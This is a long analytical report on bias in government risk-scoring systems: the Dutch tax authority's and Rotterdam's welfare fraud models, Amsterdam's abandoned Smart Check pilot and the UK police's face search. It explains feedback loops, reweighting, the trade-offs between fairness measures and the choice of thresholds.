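Rotterdam avoided the first error because it trained its model only on people it had investigated, but it was exposed to the second. The city had chosen some of those people at random and others through tips, the model's own earlier rankings or "theme" investigations, which might cover, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample, so the training cases weren't typical. That gap doesn't show which groups were harmed. If every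 method of selection had been equally good at finding offenders in every group, the extra offenders would have raised all the scores and left the ranking much the same. Braun and colleagues think the effects very likely differed between groups, but they couldn't check because they couldn't tell which people the city had picked at random.

The tax authority's model had the same weakness, since its examples also came from checked claims. At first, most were claims that staff had picked for other reasons, though some randomly selected claims were added over the years. The official 2022 analysis recommended random samples or control groups for any future model.

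### Whether the scores reinforced themselves

Once a model is in use, investigators use its scores to choose whom to check next, and the results of those checks become the labels for training the next version. Critics fear a feedback loop in which an early bias produces data that appear to confirm it. Both Dutch systems made such a loop possible. The tax authority fed the results of checks on selected claims back into its model, and Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included people the model had flagged.

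The effect of such a loop depends on how the training data treats unchecked people. In the earlier example, the model learned 8% for the Reds and 2% for the Blues. If the agency spends its next 1,000 checks on the group with the higher score, it checks every Red and finds 100 cases. It finds none among the Blues because it didn't look. If unchecked people are counted as following the rules, the model now learns 10% and 0%. Each later round will give the same result, and Blues who break the rules won't be caught.

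In the example with the tips, the loop reduces the bias. The model has learned a rate of 30% for the Blues, so the agency checks all 1,000 of them the next year and finds 100 cases. Over the two years that makes 160 cases in 1,200 checks, or about 13%, which is much closer to the true rate. Extra checks on a wrongly suspected group produce many clean records, and training on those records can correct the model's estimate. A rate that is too low doesn't get corrected this way, because a group with low scores gets few checks.

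A similar correction seems to have happened in the tax authority's model. The Ministerie van Financiën reported that the nationality indicator lost influence as the model received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. By October 2018 the indicator predicted so little for childcare claims that staff removed it. The ministry adds that clearer guidance in other languages may have reduced real mistakes, so the new examples may not fully explain the change. The correction took more than five years, during which applicants without Dutch nationality faced extra checks.

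A self-reinforcing loop is still possible for the other indicators and for Rotterdam, but the published analyses did not measure or simulate one for these systems. Braun and colleagues describe it only as a risk. To detect it, an agency would need to compare successive versions of the model against a random sample from each year.

### Secrecy and the time it took

People under investigation had little chance of discovering any of this. Parents who asked the tax authority what was wrong with their claim often got no answer, according to Amnesty International. Officials couldn't have explained why a parent was selected, because they didn't know either. In Rotterdam, auditors found that residents had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports.

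In April 2017 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip that the tax authority was recording second nationalities and checking foreign applicants more often. The regulator asked the tax authority, which replied in July that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, almost two years later, the director of the benefits division admitted that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete.

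| | Tax authority's model | Rotterdam's model |
|---|---|---|
| First use | April 2013 | 2017 |
| Last use | November 2019 | 2021 |
| Official finding or warning of bias | July 2020, by the data protection authority | 2021, by government-backed auditors |
| Detailed public account of the outcomes | April 2022, by the finance ministry | March 2023, by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED |

The official finding came seven years after first use in one case and about four years after in the other, and by then both models had selected thousands of people. Somebody could have acted sooner in each case. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013, the year the model started. After hearing the tax authority's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The authority reviewed the model's technical performance and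 yield, but by the ministry's own account it did not look properly at who was being selected until late 2019.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a Rotterdam alderman said on television that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The city later found bias in internal tests similar to the script. It changed the inputs four times, failed to remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists obtained their copy. Amsterdam later tried to remove bias from its own model before launch.

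The journalists showed the public how large the effects were. Secrecy hindered them much more than the complexity of the model's 500 decision trees. They spent nearly two years sending requests to governments across Europe, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this level of access.

Complexity was a bigger problem at the tax authority because it kept poor records. The official analysis could not recover the indicator values for 2014 or determine how much any one indicator had contributed over the years. With a saved copy of each version of the model, the ministry could have run the kind of paired test that reporters ran in Rotterdam.

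### Fines, compensation and other benefit systems

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Only part of the fine concerned the model, and the rest was for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities unnecessarily and for using nationality in the search for organised fraud. The minister accepted the findings.

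The Dutch tax office received a larger fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for keeping a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to the news agency AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The blacklist was a separate system, and the model seems to have added few people to it. In the 2024 study, the benefits division had blacklisted 28 of the 1,200 people selected by the model within a year of the check, and 34 of the 1,200 in the comparison groups.

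The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and Amnesty International warned that some would wait years for their money. The payments don't compensate anyone specifically for discrimination by the model. In December 2024 the government had still not decided whether being selected by the model should by itself entitle a person to anything. This matters most for people on rent benefit. They made about 67,000 of the 93,000 selected claims, and the parents' scheme was not designed for them.

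Other European governments have used similar tools. In November 2024, Amnesty International warned that Denmark's fraud-detection algorithms put people on benefits at risk of discrimination and excessive monitoring, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). A later Amnesty report, summarised in the organisation's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights*, also criticised risk profiling in France's residence permit system.

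The Dutch benefits agency is still trying to select claims by computer because it can't check them all by hand. For a trial on 500 rent-benefit claims in 2021, it wrote the selection rules from experience instead of reusing the old examples of correct and incorrect claims. For instance, three rent changes in quick succession could trigger a check. The official checking a claim knew why the system had picked it and told the applicant. By December 2024, the agency was running the second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit, while assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights were still unfinished.

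## Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias before launch

Rotterdam and the Dutch tax authority each used a biased model for years before any official finding or warning. Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias before using it on anyone, found some, tried to remove it, and then ran a short live trial. The case is therefore a good test of the claim that bias is discovered only after wide use.

Amsterdam's attempt is also unusually well documented. Lighthouse Reports asked the city for the model's code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city, which couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, though the main results were the same. They published the results in 2025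 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

### What Smart Check was meant to decide

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and, if it looks suspicious, sends it to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of the MIT Technology Review story. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over this first review from caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives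 too much has to pay it back.

The model scored each application and flagged those above 0.56 as worth investigating. A flag didn't lead directly to a refusal. The procedure was for one employee to check whether the flag made sense, a second to investigate and a third to make the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms.

The city wanted staff to be able to see why the model had flagged someone, so it chose an "explainable boosting machine". Like Rotterdam's model, this type adds up the results of many small decision trees. But each tree uses only one input, or sometimes a pair, so the trees for an input merge into a single curve:

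score = base + f₁(assets) + f₂(number of addresses) + … + f₁₅(last input)

A final step converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Anyone can plot f₁ and see how much a given level of assets adds to the score.

The 15 inputs also included whether the person had applied for or received benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

### Whom the city consulted

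The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard the plans in late 2021 and advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that processing so much personal data was out of proportion when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to year of birth as a risk factor. The developers carried on with the project after this advice, but they removed variables that could discriminate, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site.

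Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also opposed it. He warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that this bias would be hard to detect. Elected city councillors learned of the model only in March 2023, shortly before the trial.

### The first version and the correction

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022 it ran the first version on applications from the previous year, and staff re-examined the ones the model flagged. These checks had no consequences for the applicants.

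To test for bias, the city took the number of people in each group whom the model had wrongly flagged and divided it by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share. It differs from the false positive rate, which divides the same count by only the people with nothing wrong in their applications. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

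By this measure, the first version was biased against migrants and men. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than those with it, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Since the inputs included neither sex nor nationality, these differences must have come from other inputs.

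The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

Figures for the first version show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
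| Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but by the measure in the last row it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes.

To correct the bias, the city used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. In the version that *fairmodels* (2021) attributes to Kamiran and Calders, each combination of group and label gets a weight:

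weight = expected share of cases ÷ actual share of cases

The expected share is the share a combination would have if group and label were unrelated. For example, suppose investigators found problems in 200 of 500 past cases with a Western nationality and 300 of 500 with a non-Western one. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 250 problem cases. Western problem cases therefore get a weight of 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25, and non-Western ones get 250 ÷ 300 = 0.83. The weights are reversed for cases with nothing wrong. After weighting, the problem rate is 50% in both groups, so inputs that merely indicate nationality are much less useful to the model.

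Reweighting uses the same calculation whether investigators were prejudiced or one group really made more mistakes. It equalises the labels between groups in the training data, which is only an indirect way to equalise wrong flags. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) tested the method on two standard datasets and found that some bias remained and that the effect depended on the type of model and the trait in question.

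Amsterdam's reweighting corrected only for nationality, and there it seemed to work. On the test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis didn't cover parenthood.

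### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city says the pilot lasted from April to August, but Lighthouse Reports says it began in June.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

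The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The site gives no figures for these findings. The journalists' account of the model's performance is better supported because they worked from counts of right and wrong flags supplied by the city.

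"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrong flags. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The city would have needed roughly 6,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The real numbers of wrong flags would change this estimate, but a pilot of this size can easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that isn't there.

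It is also unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed each application at the same time, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left no current figures for caseworkers. Both accounts could be true if staff reviewed the model's choices but nobody selected applications independently.

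Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about one more year to test and improve it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on development, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the correction failed on new applicants

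The past investigations used to train the model were unrepresentative of the applications it had to score. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This probably explains why the model flagged too many applicants, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have solved that problem. Nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

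A change in the population can undo a correction even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might flag 20% of the Dutch applicants with nothing wrong and 30% of the non-Dutch ones. If 60% of the Dutch and 40% of the non-Dutch in the old files have nothing wrong, the model wrongly flags 12% of each group and passes the city's test. If 90% of the new applicants in each group have nothing wrong, the same model wrongly flags 18% of the Dutch and 27% of the non-Dutch.

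That example produces a bias against non-Dutch applicants, so a general fall in problem cases can't fully explain Amsterdam's result. Overcorrection would fit better. Reweighting can lead a model to subtract points for features common among non-Western applicants, to offset other inputs that raise their scores. If those other inputs are less common among the next year's non-Western applicants, the model still subtracts those points, and Dutch applicants end up with higher scores.

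Small subgroups made any correction less reliable. A set of 3,400 cases contains few examples of groups such as non-Western mothers. If developers adjust a model until a gap disappears in one set of files, they also fit some of that set's chance features, which will differ in the next set.

The labels were also doubtful. The city admitted that staff used subjective judgement when labelling cases as worth investigating. Staff also judged which flags in the pilot were wrong, so if they treated one group more strictly than another, the model could appear biased. Both the pilot's errors and the caseworkers' own fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Shared habits among staff could have contributed to both patterns, but no published test has examined this.

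The interpretable design was little help with any of these problems. The curves show how much each input adds to a score, but someone has to check the application to find out whether the flag was right.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The disagreement between measures in the first version wasn't a peculiarity of Amsterdam's model. For any group, four quantities are linked by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

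FPR is the false positive rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that deserves investigation. PPV, or precision, is the share of flagged people who deserve investigation. TPR, or the detection rate, is the share of people deserving investigation that the model flags.

The identity follows from counting flags. If a share p of the group are problem cases and the model finds a fraction TPR of them, it makes p × TPR correct flags per member of the group. For every correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags per member, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share of people with nothing wrong, gives the false positive rate.

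Suppose a model has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 20%, it finds 120 of the 200 problem cases and wrongly flags another 120 people, or 15% of the 800 who had nothing wrong. In the group with a base rate of 10%, it finds 60 of 100 and wrongly flags 60 of 900, or about 6.7%. A person with nothing wrong is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation in the first group, even though the model's precision and detection rate are the same in both.

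The agency could lower the first group's false positive rate to 6.7% and keep the precision at 50%, but it would then detect about 27% of the problem cases in that group, compared with 60% in the other.

This mathematics came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the identity to show that both could be right. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

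In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, so that a score of 30% means a 30% chance in both. The second is that people who turn out to have the trait get the same average score in each group. The third is that people who turn out not to have it also get the same average score in each group. All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof also applies to human decision-makers.

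The published figures for the first version of Amsterdam's model imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so some conflict between fairness measures was unavoidable on that data. As reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but a poor model can still improve on several of them together, and the conflict shrinks as the base rates get closer. The theorems therefore don't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Part of the gap between 47% and 60% may also not be real, because the base rates rest on the investigators' labels.

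### A safeguard that worked, or a system that cannot be fair

Amsterdam's experience shows that bias can be found before a model is widely used. The city found the first bias before the model had affected anyone, and saw signs of another after fewer than 1,600 applications. By contrast, the Dutch tax authority's model had selected tens of thousands of claims by the time of the official finding. But tests on stored data had suggested that Amsterdam's problem was solved, and only live use showed that it wasn't.

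Anyone arguing that the pilot worked as a safeguard would have to show that a trial of this size can reliably detect a bias large enough to matter, which is doubtful on the figures above. They would also have to show that the trial did little harm to the people wrongly flagged, and that agencies less cautious than Amsterdam would stop after a bad result. Amsterdam had the recent benefits scandal in mind, journalists were examining the model, and the alderman expected criticism if he continued.

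De Zwart draws the opposite conclusion, that the city used every recommended tool on an idea that was bad from the start. One failed model can't prove this, because this one had fixable faults, including the threshold and the unrepresentative training cases. A convincing test would need labels from randomly chosen applications, a larger trial and caseworkers screening the same applications independently. If the bias still shifted from group to group, the case against such scoring would be much stronger. The impossibility results alone aren't enough to reject such scoring, since they apply to caseworkers too.

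De Zwart also questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do. A trial could not settle that question. Someone who shares his objection would reject even an accurate model with equal error rates, but would have to explain why a caseworker's suspicion, which also draws on past cases, is more acceptable.

The city has gone back to caseworkers, whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals in the city's test. In October 2023, a month before the project ended, the city executive agreed with its auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

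## Face search in the UK Police National Database

Amsterdam gave up its welfare model because a short trial left doubts about discrimination, but British police kept using the software that searches their shared collection of arrest photographs after a test found it was biased. Police chiefs learned in September 2024, from a government-commissioned test, that the software produced more false matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They ordered a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order the following month. The public heard about the test only in December 2025.

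### How a search works and who is at risk

The Police National Database lets forces across the UK share intelligence. Its face search compares a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. The pictures of unknown people come from CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media, according to the *Summary* (2025) of the test published by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office says police run about 25,000 searches a month. Police call the search retrospective because it happens after the event, whereas live cameras scan people as they pass.

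An officer submits the picture, called the probe image. The software finds the face, extracts a set of numerical features and compares them with the stored features of the custody images, giving each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the images whose scores reach a set threshold, up to a set maximum number. A trained operator looks through these candidates and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer.

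Suppose the three most similar custody images score 0.86, 0.81 and 0.77. The operator sees two candidates if the threshold is 0.8 and none if it is 0.9. With no threshold, the software fills the list every time, so if police have never photographed the person in the probe image, every candidate is the wrong person.

A false match puts the candidate at risk. This person is already in the database, normally doesn't know that the search took place, and may become a suspect in someone else's crime. The unknown person in the picture is not harmed and might even benefit. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, reported that the database includes large numbers of people whom police never charged. A judge ruled in 2012 that keeping photographs of people released without charge was unlawful. In 2021 the biometrics commissioner, an independent overseer,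 found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026).

The database also reflects whom police have arrested. In official figures from the early 2020s, Black people made up about 10% of arrests but 4% of the population of England and Wales. If the custody images have a similar mix, even software that picked wrong candidates at random would pick Black people at more than twice their share of the population.

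### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use and described the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, plus some teenage police cadets. Of these, 168 were White, 111 Black and 98 Asian. The laboratory added a custody-style photograph of each person to about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. The real images included about 30,000 of men and 30,000 of women from each of the three ethnic groups.

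The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in this database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people whose photograph it had left out, so any candidate above the threshold was an error. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one such candidate.

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. In 1,000 such searches for each group, one would therefore expect fewer than one search with a false match for White people, 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. Splitting the groups by sex shows that Black women had by far the highest rate:

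| Searches with a false match, per 1,000 for people not in the database | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| White women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Asian men | 0 | 4 | 53 | 158 |
| Asian women | 0 | 0 | 30 | 209 |
| Black men | 0 | 0 | 4 | 62 |
| Black women | 0 | 12 | 99 | 385 |

The table groups rates by the demographic group of the person searched for. But most wrong candidates came from the same group as the person in the probe image, so a high rate for Black women mostly endangers other Black women. The rate also varied by age. At 0.8, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

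A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test, but it also made the software miss more people who were in the database. In 1,000 searches for such people, it missed 81 at 0.9, compared with 10 at 0.8. At 0.9, it failed to return the right person in 17% of searches for Black men and 1% of searches for Asian men. The stricter setting therefore protects innocent Black people in the database, but it also makes Black offenders harder to find, which may be bad for their victims.

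Some of these rates are imprecise. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, which implies that the false matches came from photographs of one person. The exact ratio between the groups is therefore uncertain, but the laboratory found that a difference this large was very unlikely to be due to chance.

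### Why the real error rates are unknown

The real database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so it contains many more lookalikes. Suppose a search has a probability p of producing a false match in the test, and the real database has k times as many images of people from the same group. If each image adds an independent chance of error, the new probability is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the 19 million images have the same demographic mix as arrests, about 190,000 of them show Black women, roughly 6.4 times the number in the test, and 2.5 million show White women, 84 times the number. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate would then rise from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for White women. The ratio between the two rates would fall from about 100 to one to about six to one.

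This is a sketch, because lookalikes are not independent of one another and CCTV stills are usually worse than the laboratory's photographs. Blur can change the scores of both right and wrong matches. Still, the sketch shows that the test's error rates and ratios do not carry over directly to live searches.

The laboratory also concluded that whom police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. It recalculated its results for probe images with the same ethnic mix as arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian and Black people together made up 56% of the wrong top candidates but only about 18% of arrests. That calculation still used the evenly balanced test database, so the real share may differ.

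### Known for years before publication

According to Wilding, police began using face search on the database in the spring of 2014, though the Home Office dates it to 2013. Forces ran 3,360 searches in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021, when the current algorithm arrived, and 85,000 in 2022. The Home Office tested the new algorithm in 2022 and found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as before. But the tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, according to official documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

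After police chiefs received the National Physical Laboratory's findings in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council restored the old setting. The council acknowledges in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex.

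The forces had a reasonable concern, since failing to identify a rapist also harms people. The strength of their argument depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the true matches. If the results were similar for police images, most of the lost leads would have been false. But a blurred picture of the right person also gets a low score, so the change probably removed many true matches too. Police could check by running the same probe images at both settings and following up every candidate, but neither the council nor the Home Office has published figures of this kind.

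Neither body would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using in December 2025, but there are two clues. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. At those thresholds, false positive rates differed greatly between groups. The second clue is in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), in which CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises an official inspection. It reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned a possible match. Under the stricter setting, the share had been 14%.

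The Home Office said in December 2025 that the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold was about 0.8 or lower, those circumstances included the setting in everyday use.

Few people outside the Home Office and the police knew any of this before then. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this "disappointing". Earlier that year the police inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face search and to run a search before closing any investigation that had a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. It is unclear whether the inspectors knew about the test.

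Bias that nobody has measured needs a different remedy from bias that officials have measured but not disclosed. Until 2022, the main problem may have been that nobody had measured the software's bias. Wilding and Boffey report that earlier versions had similar biases, but they don't say when anyone first measured them. After 2022, the problem was that officials had measured the bias and kept the results to themselves. Forces ran fewer than 160,000 searches in the eight years to 2021 and more than 250,000 in 2024 alone, so most searches took place when the Home Office already had evidence of bias.

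The algorithm's complexity had little to do with the delay. The laboratory measured the disparity using photographs, volunteers and access to the software, without examining the algorithm's weights. The Home Office could have commissioned the same test before the 2021 upgrade.

### What may have caused the bias

A face-recognition model usually learns from photographs labelled with the identity of the person shown. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces similar features for photographs of the same person and different features for photographs of different people. If the training set includes few Black women, the model has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart, and it may give a high similarity score to photographs of two different women.

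That would fit the British results, but Cognitec's training data are not public, and the laboratory measured errors without investigating their cause. Too few Black faces in the data would not alone explain the pattern, because at a threshold of 0.8 the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%, well below the 5.3% for Asian men. If a gap in the training data is responsible, it may be a shortage of Black women's faces in particular.

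The best evidence that training data matter comes from NIST, the US standards institute. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates often varied between countries by a factor of 100. But some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

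Chinese developers probably trained their models on more East Asian faces, which would explain the exception. But NIST didn't have the training data, and the algorithms also differed in other ways. Training the same model twice, changing only the mix of faces, would be a firmer test. NIST's result still makes it unlikely that East Asian faces are inherently harder for software to tell apart.

*Gender Shades* (2018), an earlier test by Buolamwini and Gebru, made the concern widely known. They gave photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to three commercial programs that guess a person's sex. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two collections of photographs that developers used for testing, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could score well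 overall while being wrong about many darker-skinned women. The study didn't examine the data the programs had learned from. Its figures can't be applied to police searches, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising that person.

Progress since then hasn't removed the problem. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, on the best-performing system as of March 2025. For every false positive among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, the system produced 358 among West African women older than 65. The comparison uses two extremes, but it shows that the most accurate system overall can still have large gaps between groups.

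### Whether officers catch the errors

The Home Office replies that the software does not make decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine a potential match and look for other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office says these safeguards existed before the test and protect the public from the algorithm's bias.

They failed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer from Southampton. Wilding reports that two officers arrested him at his home in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had been working at the time of the burglary and had never been to the town. He waited ten hours in a cell for officers from Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary. When they showed him a picture of the suspect, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and the officers laughed at the lack of resemblance.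 They released him at about 2 a.m.

Choudhury did not learn that face search had picked him out until after he complained. Thames Valley Police wrote to him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", which it knew was a wider issue. But it denied racial profiling, because officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. He says police took the custody photograph in 2021, when they mistook him for a suspect after he was attacked on a night out. They released him without charge and kept the picture.

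One wrongful arrest can't show that bias caused the match, since software with equal error rates for every ethnic group would also make mistakes. But the laboratory's results indicate that a false match of this kind is more likely for an Asian man than for a White man. The force's second argument is weaker, because if officers compared the pictures and still arrested him, their comparison didn't correct the software's error.

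Wilding reports that in November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested as a stalking suspect. He was 32nd on the software's list of suggested matches, so a person must have chosen him over 31 images that the software had rated as more similar. It isn't clear which database the force had searched.

Checking candidates is difficult because the software has already picked them from a very large collection as the faces most like the probe image. Even good checking may leave the disparity in place. The laboratory didn't test officers' checks, but suppose they reject nine in ten false matches, whatever the person's race. In the test at 0.8, searches with a remaining false match would fall from 99 to about 10 per 1,000 for Black women, and from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 for White women. Far fewer people would be harmed, but the ratio would stay the same.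 To remove the disparity, officers would have to be much better at rejecting false matches for Black women than for White women.

The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police use face search. According to CaraComp's account of its findings in November 2026, some officers placed "excessive reliance" on potential matches without carrying out enough checks. Forces didn't always record their use of the software and held custody images they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

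These findings show that the checks sometimes fail, but not how often. The patchy records also weaken the best figure in the police's favour. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database, according to the chiefs' council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. A force that doesn't record why someone became a suspect may not realise it has a wrongful arrest to report. The figure also wouldn't include people whom police questioned and then let go.

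### The replacement and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory has tested it. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says the algorithm can combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance" at some settings. The *Summary* doesn't give the error rates or the settings.

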